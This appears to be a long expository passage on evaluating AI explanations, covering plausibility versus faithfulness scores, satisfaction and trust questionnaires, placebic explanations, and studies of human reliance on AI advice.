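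ERASER has three scores for agreement. Suppose a person marks four words of a review and a model marks three, two of which the person also marked.

- **IoU F1** counts a marked passage as a match if its IoU with a human passage is above 0.5, and then combines the precision and recall of these matches. Here the IoU is 2/5 = 0.4, so there is no match.
- **Token F1** combines precision and recall word by word. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4, which gives an F1 of 0.57.
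- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision–recall curve, is for methods that give every word a score. It is high if the words that people marked come near the top of the ranking.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers remove words and record how the model's output changes. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted category when the highlighted words are removed. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.6, which suggests that the words mattered. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted words are kept, so a lower value is better. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, sufficiency is 0.1.

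DeYoung and colleagues scored words using attention, gradients and LIME, with random scores as a baseline. Attention is the set of weights a network uses to combine information from different words. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. The table shows agreement (AUPRC) and comprehensiveness for three of the datasets. The comprehensiveness figures are averages over removals of between 1 and 50 per cent of the words.

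| Word scores | Medical articles: agreement | Medical articles: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: agreement | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
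| Random | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On the medical articles, attention ranked the passages that people had marked far above the rest, but removing its top words barely changed the output. On film reviews, the two measures ranked the three methods in opposite orders. On sentence pairs, LIME did best on both. A method can therefore score well on both agreement and faithfulness, but its agreement score alone doesn't show whether it is faithful.

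The result for medical articles needs some caution because the model was poor at the task, with an F1 of 0.429, and no method found words whose removal changed its output much. The model may have made little use of any particular passage.

Another comparison in ERASER does not use the removal test. In one design, a first network selects words and a second classifies the text from those words alone, so we know which words the second network used. DeYoung and colleagues trained this system on sentence pairs with and without the human marks. It classified almost equally well, with an F1 of 0.917 with the marks and 0.903 without them, but its token agreement with people was 0.692 with the marks and only 0.379 without them. Both selections were faithful in the limited sense that the second network saw no other words, despite their different agreement with people. Neither selection shows why the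 first network chose those words, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting claims of built-in interpretability without a test.

These models were small by current standards, but a conflict between the two properties has been found again. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared three kinds of highlighted explanation. Explanations that show interactions between spans of text did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between their comprehensiveness and their agreement with annotators.

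### Testing the model instead

Human annotations can still be useful for another purpose. If a saliency map is known to be faithful, its overlap with people's marks shows whether the model relies on the evidence that people think it should. The snow map's low score would then correctly show that the husky classifier relies on snow instead of the evidence people marked.

In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) measure overlap for every input with IoU, precision and recall, then sort the inputs by these scores and by whether the model was right. A correct output with low overlap deserves attention because the model may have been right for a bad reason.

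They tried this with a dermatologist and a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. An outline of the lesion served as the human mask, and LIME supplied the explanations. Sorting the photographs revealed many that the network had correctly classified as benign, but because of artefacts outside the lesion. In this dataset the artefacts appeared only in benign cases, but in a clinic they might appear beside a malignant lesion. After half an hour with the examples, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model."

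Low overlap did not always indicate a problem with the network. In some photographs, the network also used the skin around the lesion, which the dermatologist found interesting because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge. In a second case study, on beer reviews, a researcher found low-overlap reviews in which the annotations were wrong or incomplete. A low score can therefore come from a fault in the model, the explanation or the human annotations. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, treats a low token F1 as a sign of a less interpretable explanation, which considers only the second of these causes.

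The dermatologist's verdict also depends on LIME being right that the model used the artefacts. One could check this directly by covering an artefact and seeing whether the model's output changes. Boggust and colleagues consider the fidelity of saliency methods important but separate from their own question.

That kind of check is harder with large language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual removal tests are unreliable for them. A language model may give the same answer after the relevant words are removed, because it falls back on what it learned in training, or change its answer because a comma is missing. If researchers can't establish that an explanation is faithful, they can't use its overlap with human marks to judge the model.

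Some recent work on images evaluates faithfulness and plausibility separately. *There is More to Attention* (2025) tests faithfulness by inserting and removing pixels, and plausibility by measuring agreement with records of where people look. In medical imaging, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) measures the share of a saliency map's total weight that falls inside regions marked by experts. That share is informative about the model only if the map is faithful.

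### Whose marks, and which score

Even as a measure of plausibility, overlap assumes that there is one human answer to match. In six of the ERASER datasets, Cohen's kappa between annotators (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Some of the original annotators had also marked only enough text to support the answer, so an explanation that highlighted other good evidence would lose precision. DeYoung and colleagues collected complete annotations for several datasets to reduce this problem. The instructions given to annotators also affect what counts as correct. When neither sentence in a pair supported or contradicted the other, annotators were allowed to mark words only in the second, so any highlighting in the first counts as an error.

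People disagree more about subjective material. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two collections of social media posts in which annotators had marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. Agreement on the words, on a similar scale, was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese ones. Researchers usually keep only the words that a majority marked, which hides the disagreement. Muscato and colleagues recommend weights instead, much like those in the Mohseni masks. Overall, their results favour weights, but on the Portuguese posts a model trained on majority marks did best on all three agreement scores.

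Their results also show that the choice of score can change which version of a model counts as more plausible. On the English posts, one version learned from the words that a majority of annotators marked, and another from the words that any annotator marked. The first had a higher AUPRC (0.745 against 0.239), while the second had a higher IoU F1 (0.495 against 0.141).

Karagoz and colleagues find a similar dependence for images. They represented the same objects as filled regions, boundaries, boxes and points, then scored saliency maps with five families of measures, each with and without a cut-off. The results depended on the combination of representation, measure and cut-off, and some measures were much more sensitive to the cut-off than others. For example, a compact map tends to match a filled region, while a map that follows edges may score better against a boundary.

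The value of human annotations also depends on the annotators' expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson even though a doctor would notice that the reasoning is wrong. Marks from Mechanical Turk workers are adequate for cats and dogs, but for a diagnosis they would show only what looks relevant to laypeople.

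## Satisfaction and understanding: what users feel and what they know

Researchers often evaluate an explanation by asking people who have used the system whether the explanation was satisfying and whether they now understand the system. A questionnaire is quick and cheap, suits any kind of explanation and needs no answer key. But it records what users feel, and they can feel that they understand a system when they don't.

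Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues distinguish satisfaction from understanding in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and propose ways to measure each. They developed their measures for an explainable AI research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The same four researchers published a revised version, *Measures for explainable AI*, in 2023.

### From explanation to performance

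Hoffman and colleagues start from a causal chain in which instruction gives users a first mental model, their beliefs about how the system works and when it fails. Good explanations that users also find satisfying improve this mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance with the system. For example, someone who reads that the husky classifier relies on snow might find this clear and satisfying, stop trusting the classifier on winter photographs, and correct its mistakes there.

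Hoffman and colleagues call the chain a hypothesis and want researchers to measure its parts separately, instead of measuring only satisfaction, the easiest to measure, and assuming that the rest follows. In the 2023 article they go further and call the chain "deficient" as a psychological model, although they keep it as a guide to what needs measuring. They add a second diagram without fixed stages, because people rarely make sense of a complex system in one go. Users may notice a gap in what they know, tell themselves a story about how the system works, and then judge whether the story is plausible.

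The researchers also argue that whether a text explains anything depends on what the user already knows and wants to find out. A user who asks how to avoid the system's failures wants to prevent mistakes, while one who asks why it did not give a different answer wants to understand a single decision. A text that satisfies one of them could be useless to the other.

### Four questionnaires

Explanation goodness is how independent researchers judge an explanation's properties, apart from its use. Explanation satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after using it. Hoffman and colleagues wrote a questionnaire for each. The Goodness Checklist has seven yes-or-no items, and the people who fill it in should not have built the system. The Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The table shows six pairs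 of items in shortened form.

| Subject | Goodness Checklist | Satisfaction Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Helps me understand how the tool works | I understand how the tool works |
| Detail | Is sufficiently detailed | Has sufficient detail |
| Completeness | Is sufficiently complete | Seems complete |
| Use | Helps me know how to use the tool | Tells me how to use the tool |
| Accuracy | Lets me know how accurate the tool is | Shows me how accurate the tool is |
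| Trust | Lets me know how trustworthy the tool is | Lets me judge when to trust the tool |

Both questionnaires also include an item on whether the explanation is satisfying, and the Satisfaction Scale has one on whether it is useful to the user's goals. The 2023 version of the scale omits the item on trust and has seven items.

The items are so similar that the two questionnaires differ mainly in who answers and when. Some checklist items are therefore awkward, because they ask a judge who has never worked with the tool questions meant for a user, such as whether the explanation is satisfying and whether it helps "me" know how to use the tool. Comparing the two sets of answers can still be informative. If independent judges approve of an explanation and users do not, the explanation may be clear but not tell users what they wanted to know.

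Users fill in the Curiosity Checklist when they ask for an explanation of an AI. They tick their reasons for asking from a list of six, which includes wanting to know what the AI will do next, wanting to know why it did not make some other decision, and having been surprised by it. Existing curiosity questionnaires were unsuitable because they treat curiosity as a personality trait and ask, for instance, whether someone likes discovering new places. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the number of ticks could measure how deep a user's curiosity goes. They want to monitor curiosity because an explanation can suppress it by overwhelming people with detail or making them feel ignorant, and so leave a faulty mental model in place.

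The fourth questionnaire measures trust with eight statements, again rated from 1 to 5. Most come from a scale that Cahour and Forzy developed for drivers learning to use cruise control, and the rest from other scales for automation and robots. Hoffman and colleagues did not test the new combination, but they infer that it is reliable because its items resemble those in scales other researchers had tested.

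A high score on this scale is not always a good result, as the husky experiment showed. One item is "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and nobody should agree with that about a system that makes mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues say that distrust can be justified, so the score needs to be compared with how good the system is. They also recommend asking for ratings several times during an experiment, since trust can collapse after one strange mistake and recover later.

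### The evidence for the Satisfaction Scale

A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Hoffman and colleagues first tested the Satisfaction Scale by asking experts whether its items belonged there. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people who worked on explainable AI or related subjects marked each of nine draft items as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The researchers turned the answers into a content validity ratio, which runs from −1 to +1:

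CVR = 2n/N − 1

Here N is the number of raters and n is the number who marked the item as essential or useful. If 25 of 35 raters did so, the ratio is 2 × 25/35 − 1 = 0.43.

Counting "useful but not essential" as support makes the test lenient. Two of the three possible answers count in the item's favour, so raters who marked the form at random would produce an average ratio of 0.33. The reported averages were 0.43 for raters with doctorates, 0.60 for computer scientists, 0.43 for those who called themselves researchers and 0.57 for others. Two of these four groups fell short of 0.50, which Hoffman and colleagues cite as the minimum average. Hoffman and colleagues still considered the agreement reasonably high, given the number of raters.

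The item stating that the explanation contains irrelevant details confused many raters, and the researchers dropped it. It was the only item for which agreement meant dissatisfaction, so a user who tends to agree with whatever a questionnaire states will now appear satisfied.

The next test was for internal consistency, meaning that people who give a high rating on one item tend to give high ratings on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

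α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of items. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1. The scale's alpha was 0.86, which is high. The researchers also report an average correlation of 0.71 between items, and the two figures do not fit together well. With eight items, a correlation of 0.71 would normally give an alpha of about 0.95, and an alpha of 0.86 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

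It is also unclear whose answers produced the alpha. If they came from the 35 experts, the figure shows only that experts who considered one item necessary tended to consider the others necessary too. Even an alpha from real users would show only that the items measure the same thing, which might be satisfaction or a general liking for the system.

The last test checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. The researchers wrote bad versions, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some mistakes. Eight students and junior researchers from the institute where two of the scale's four developers worked then used the scale to rate explanations. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00.

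Hoffman and colleagues report F(1,6) = .455 with p < .08 for this comparison, but an F of 0.455 would give a p of about 0.53. The published averages and standard deviations, with four raters in each group, give an F of about 4.55 and a p of about 0.077, so they probably misplaced the decimal point. The corrected p is still above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The reported average of 42.75 is also too high for eight items worth at most 5 points each, which can total no more than 40. Nine items could reach that average, so the volunteers may have used the draft that still contained the confusing item.

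The difference between good and bad explanations was large, and a bigger study might well confirm it. But eight people are too few to support the 2018 report's conclusion that the scale is valid. The 2023 article leaves out the ratio, the alpha and the F test. It refers only to small-scale, targeted studies, and says that psychometric research to establish the validity of such scales would be valuable. Two years earlier, *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) had described the scales as validated. Three of the scale's four developers were on the team that wrote it.

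Other researchers have since used the measures, and according to the 2023 article, which gives no figures, their work validated some of the measures. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that the Satisfaction Scale reflects what experts in the field think an explanation should do and was not designed for untrained people. They combined some of its ideas with items from other questionnaires into a 30-item survey for lay users. The items fell into three groups, each with an alpha above 0.8, but they too leave the survey's reliability and validity across studies to future work.

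### Finding out what users believe

A mental model is harder to measure than satisfaction because researchers have to draw it out of people and then decide how good it is. Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen methods from psychology and education. The table shows five, with the strengths and weaknesses they note.

| Method | What the user does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with reasons | Predicts the output for a test case, says how confident they are and why | Quick | Someone has to analyse the reasons, and the choice of cases needs justifying |
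| Teach-back | Explains the system in their own words | Rich, and helps the user learn | Slow to transcribe and analyse |
| Diagramming | Draws the concepts and how they relate | Thorough | Takes time |
| Finding faults | Picks out what is wrong in a flawed explanation | Exposes oversimplified beliefs | Researchers must plant the faults |
| Think-aloud | Talks through a task while doing it | Rich | Produces a great deal of material |

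The studies in the 2023 article combined several of these methods. Two software agents competed in a strategy game, and participants watched a replay that paused every few decisions. At each pause, they predicted an agent's next move. After seeing the move, they described it and explained why they thought the agent had made it. In one study, they also described what they thought were errors in the agent's reasoning.

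Asking people for the reasons behind their predictions is informative because they can predict a system's output correctly with a false idea of how it works. For example, the reasons show whether someone who predicts that the system will label a winter photograph "wolf" has noticed the snow.

To score a mental model, Hoffman and colleagues break an expert's account into propositions, simple statements that link two concepts, and count how many of them also appear in the user's account. Their example is an expert's description of cruise control:

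- A control unit detects the rotation of the drive shaft from a magnet mounted on it, and calculates the car's speed.
- The unit controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage.
- The cruise control adjusts the engine speed until someone disengages it.

They count ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions (such as "the control unit calculates the car's speed") in this account. A user who mentions three of the six propositions has a mental model that is 50 per cent complete.

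False beliefs do not lower a completeness score. Suppose the same user also thinks that cruise control brakes the car when it goes downhill, which is false according to the researchers' own "good" explanation. The score is still 50 per cent. To capture the mistake, an experimenter would also have to calculate the share of the user's statements that are correct, which here is three out of four.

The score also depends heavily on the expert's account. The example account omits that cruise control holds the car at the speed the driver has chosen, so a user who understood this but nothing about magnets or motors would get no credit for knowing the device's purpose. The account is close to the "bad" explanation of cruise control from the test with eight volunteers, which also described a magnet on the drive shaft and a motor connected to the accelerator linkage. The "good" explanation was that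 the device stores the car's speed and accelerates when the car falls below it.

An expert can easily write a good account of how cruise control works, but there may be no full account of a large neural network to compare with the user's. Researchers can then score the user's account only on what they have established by experiment, such as whether a classifier's output changes when they remove the snow from an image.

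Different methods can also give different results for the same person. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people with better diagrams did not predict a system's behaviour better, and another in which people controlled a simulated factory process well although their understanding was limited or even wrong. They therefore recommend more than one method. To save effort, they suggest eliciting mental models from only 10 to 12 representative participants. If those with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure performance alone.

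### Explanations without information

According to the chain, explanations that satisfy users should also improve their mental models. One way to test this is to use a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but carries no information. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher approached 120 people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. For a small request of five pages, 60 per cent agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher said only that they had to make copies, which is true of everyone who wants to use a copier, 93 per cent agreed.

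Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with an app that recommended meals. They asked 30 people with an IT background to draw up a weight-loss plan for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm. The other ten saw "real" explanations, for example that the algorithm used the details to calculate how many calories she needed, along with a certainty score. The app always recommended a salad for lunch. The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed or strongly agreed with three statements, and how many chose the salad.

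| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Found that the explanations made it more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues give only descriptive results because the groups were so small. The ratings also differed somewhat, with six people strongly agreeing that they trusted the algorithm after real explanations and three after placebic ones. The experiment therefore cannot show that placebic explanations work as well as real ones, but it gives reason to doubt that ratings of this kind measure understanding.

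The app was a mock-up with prepared recommendations and no algorithm, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that never took place. Six of the ten people who read those explanations felt that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data.

The choice of salad is weaker evidence, because one of the placebic texts was not entirely empty. It said that people would get the best result with the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. The mention of the algorithm adds nothing to the promise of the best result, but several participants cited that promise when they explained their choice. Someone might reasonably pick the salad because of the promise without being persuaded by the empty reason.

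*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment that also tested what people had learned. Its 189 participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. An online calculator supplied the right answers. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. A third of them received nothing more. Another third also read a placebic explanation, such as that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The last third read what the researchers call an actionable explanation, which adds information that people can use on new cases. For the same person, it might say that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. All participants then completed ten test cases without explanations.

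On the test, people who had read actionable explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read placebic explanations and 2.87 years for those who had read none. The actionable group's error was significantly smaller than the placebic group's (p = .0025), but not significantly smaller than that of the group without explanations (p = .073). The actionable group did earn significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. The placebic group did about as well as the group without explanations, with average errors within half a year of each other (equivalence test, p = .036).

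However, people were as satisfied with the AI agent that gave placebic explanations as with the one that gave actionable ones, to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .048). An experimenter who had measured only satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the explanations that taught people something.

The result applies to Shymanski and colleagues' own questions, which differ from those of Hoffman and colleagues. Two of Shymanski and colleagues' three items on satisfaction with the agent were about enjoyment, and people can enjoy an agent equally whatever it explains. Three other items were about whether the explanations had helped people understand the cases, which is closer to the Satisfaction Scale. On these items, the researchers found neither a significant difference (p = .091) nor equivalence, so questions about understanding may be somewhat able to detect an empty explanation,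 though the experiment does not show how well.

Whichever explanations they had read, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session and thought the explanations more helpful (error correlated at −0.39 with satisfaction and −0.32 with helpfulness). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that success makes people satisfied, whatever the quality of the explanation. The design may have strengthened this effect. Participants saw their error and their bonus after every test answer and filled in the questionnaire at the end, so they may have credited the practice session for how well they had done.

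Shymanski and colleagues expected placebic explanations to raise satisfaction with the practice session above the level of the group without explanations, but they did not (p = .61). The researchers also cite two studies in which placebic explanations improved people's view of a decision when a human seemed to be responsible for it, but not when a machine did. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants who saw weak explanations that made little sense to humans underestimated an image classifier's accuracy. Empty text often does no harm to ratings while odd highlights do, perhaps because a vague sentence gives the reader nothing to object to and a highlight in the wrong part of a picture looks like a mistake.

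Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing any new explanation with a placebic one as well as with none. If people rate a system more highly with an explanation than without, the reason may be its content or merely that they received one. Only the comparison with a placebo can distinguish these two causes.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can be satisfied with a real explanation and still overestimate what they have learned from it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's overconfidence about how well they understand complex systems. Most people think they know how a zip works because they mistake knowing what it does for knowing how its parts make it work. When they try to explain it, they notice the gap and rate their understanding lower.

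Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read explanations of an AI model. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and another 107 took part online. Participants saw SHAP-based explanations of single outputs in a display like a spreadsheet, and tried to work out from them how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model, but rated their understanding lower after the researchers had tested it.

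Local explanations seem well suited to producing this illusion. Suppose a display shows that an income of $40,000 lowered one borrower's predicted risk of default. The model may use income differently for people with large debts, or ignore it above a certain level, and the explanation of a single case doesn't rule this out. A user could still easily conclude that a higher income always lowers the risk.

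Ratings may fall because the first ones were too high or because a hard test made people underestimate themselves. To tell which, an experimenter has to compare the ratings with people's test scores. Either way, the fall shows that a rating depends on when the researcher asks for it, and most researchers give their questionnaires before anything has challenged the user's understanding.

Mueller and colleagues warn that extra explanatory material may lead people to find a system more trustworthy without understanding it any better. In the causal chain, the explanation would then raise trust directly, without improving the mental model that is supposed to justify that trust.

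The experiment by Silva and colleagues gives some idea of how strong the links are. Its 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short stories with the help of a virtual agent, which was set up to give wrong advice on 5 of the 14 main questions. One group saw no explanations, and the other seven each saw a different kind, such as a decision tree, similar earlier cases, or a description of what would have to change to make another answer more likely. Afterwards, all participants rated the agent's explainability on the 30-item survey and their trust in it on an established scale.

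Rated explainability had a correlation of 0.56 with trust, but only 0.15 with the number of questions people answered correctly. The second correlation is statistically significant, but the ratings account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. The correlation with trust may be inflated, because the same people filled in both questionnaires one after the other, and someone in a generous mood will give high marks on both.

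Ratings may depend little on what people saw. Participants who received no explanations gave the agent an average of 158 on a survey that runs from 30 to 210 points, well above the midpoint of 120, although most of the items concern explanations. The survey did pick up some differences. People who saw a table of probabilities for each answer gave the agent 145, significantly lower than the scores for all the other kinds of explanation. But the researchers had written all the explanations by hand, so there was no model to understand, and the differences reflected only what people liked or found easy to follow.

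### Uses for a satisfaction score

Satisfaction is still worth measuring because it can show designers what to fix. Users may say, for example, that an explanation lacks detail or doesn't cover how to use the system, which designers could not learn from a score for correct predictions. Answers to separate items are more useful for this than the total. The 2023 article recommends using the questionnaire to start an interview, following up an answer such as "I was surprised" with questions about what the user believes.

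Ratings can also measure effort. When people worked through rules about what aliens eat, their difficulty ratings mostly rose with the time they took. Outside the laboratory, people may not read an explanation they find tiresome, even if it would have taught them a lot.

Hoffman and colleagues recall that developers of early medical programs added explanations because doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. They suggest that the most direct test of an explainable system may be whether people adopt it, but they also observe that many users will adopt a system with shallow explanations. Satisfaction scores can therefore help a company judge whether customers will accept its product, but a hospital cannot rely on them to judge whether doctors will notice a wrong diagnosis.

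The timing of the questions also matters. Mueller and colleagues describe experiments with a simulated diagnosis system in which explanations affected satisfaction and trust only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Explanations of single decisions raised satisfaction at the time, while explanations of how the system worked affected people's final judgement of how well they understood it. A single questionnaire at the end could miss the rise in satisfaction.

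Respondents' expertise may also matter. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task, and limit their own conclusions to people who know little about either the task or machine learning. A pension adviser would probably notice that "filing at 70 brings the most benefits" is not a reason to file at 70. But experts can also have the illusion of understanding, and someone who knows a subject well may not know how a model handles it.

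A satisfaction score is perhaps most useful alongside a test of what the person knows. Users who do badly on the test and are dissatisfied will probably be cautious with the system or ask for help. Satisfied users who do badly have no reason to do either, and researchers who relied on a questionnaire alone would count them as successes.

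## Trust, reliance and better decisions

Users who are satisfied with a system may follow its advice more often, which helps them only when the advice is right. To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers need to distinguish what people say about a system from what they do with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, but they can observe reliance by comparing people's decisions with the advice they received.

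Trust and reliance are only moderately related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they would rely on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often (r = 0.425), but their answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed them. People who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on the system less.

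People can also rely heavily on a model in cases where they shouldn't. Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Joint accuracy is the share of cases that the person gets right with the model's help.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a person decides 100 yes-or-no cases with help from a model that is right on 80 of them. The table shows what might happen with and without an explanation.

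| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | 72 | 76 |
| Overrides the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 4 |
| Agrees with the model | 84 | 92 |
| Decides correctly | 80 | 80 |

The explanation raises agreement from 84 to 92 cases, because the person now accepts 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones. A researcher who counted agreement as success would report an eight-point improvement, although the person's accuracy stays at 80.

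Whether extra agreement pays off depends on how good the model is. For yes-or-no cases,

joint accuracy = p × f + (1 − p) × o

where p is the model's accuracy, f is how often the person follows it when it is right, and o is how often the person overrides it when it is wrong. In the example, the explanation raises f from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers o from 0.40 to 0.20. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise joint accuracy from 85 to 87.5 per cent. With a model that was right 60 per cent of the time, it would lower joint accuracy from 70 to 65 per cent. An explanation that merely makes people more compliant can therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another.

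Agreement also includes cases in which the person would have given the model's answer anyway. Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave these out. They ask people for an answer before and after the advice, and calculate two scores from the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was wrong and the model right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
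- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was right and the model wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the person in the example would get 70 cases right alone, 60 of the 80 on which the model is right and 10 of the 20 on which it is wrong, and never changes an answer the model agrees with. She should then switch in the 20 cases where only the model is right and stand firm in the 10 where only she is right. Without the explanation, she switches in 12 of the 20 (a score of 0.6) and stands firm in 8 of the 10 (0.8). With the explanation, the scores are 0.8 and 0.4. Joint accuracy is 80% in both conditions, so it does not reveal that the explanation makes her better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice.

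*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation. These intervals are wide, so the direction of the effects is better established than their size.

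To calculate these two scores, researchers must ask people for an answer before showing them the model's advice, and this may change how people use the advice. In an earlier experiment, Green and Chen found that people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's recommendation. Reliance may therefore look more appropriate in a study that uses these scores than it would be in an office where people see the advice straight away.

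### Better than either alone

The person in the example scores 70 alone and 80 with the model, but the model would also score 80 without her. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term complementary performance for a team that does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In the example, the team would need at least 81 right decisions to achieve this.

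Earlier studies had often reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate than people were, either alone or working with it. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people working with the AI 74.6 per cent and the AI alone 87.0 per cent. When the AI is more accurate, people can improve by following it more often, whether or not they understand it.

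A human-AI team may be worth having even if it does not achieve complementary performance, which means outperforming both the person and the AI working alone. If the law requires a human decision, for example, the useful comparison is with the person alone. But a claim that people and AI correct each other's mistakes requires comparing the team with both.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes replacing the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded because it depends on how each case turned out. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the model predicts that both will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded definition, following the model was appropriate for the first applicant and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told the cases apart in advance. Fok and Weld prefer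 a strategy-graded definition, under which people should follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would.

They also show that people can rely on an AI perfectly, as graded by outcomes, and still make poor decisions. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time and whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Both rely on it perfectly, accepting its right answers and otherwise working alone. Avery is right 80 per cent of the time when working alone and Blake 50 per cent, so with the AI Avery is right 82 per cent of the time and Blake 55 per cent.

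The strategy-graded definition is the better guide for a decision maker, but it is harder to use in an experiment. Experimenters can score outcomes from an answer key, but to score strategies they would need to know the expected accuracy of the person and the AI on each kind of case. Averaging over many cases also removes much of the bad luck that concerns Fok and Weld, so outcome-graded scores remain useful as long as experimenters report joint accuracy alongside them.

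### The same explanations in a proxy task and a real decision

Most of the simulation experiments described so far use a proxy task, a simplified task that stands in for the decision people would really make. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results from such a task hold for the real decision. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and used a simulated AI that classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a given percentage of its nutrients. The AI was right on 75 per cent of the meals.

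In half of the trials, the AI's explanation was a set of four photographs of meals it considered similar. In the other half, the explanation was a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. For example, the AI might present churros and chocolate as similar to sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, or list avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

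In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, another 102 judged the meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its advice without explanations, and 65 saw advice with both kinds of explanation. The table compares the two kinds.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: AI's decisions predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
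| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: accuracy when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: accuracy when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

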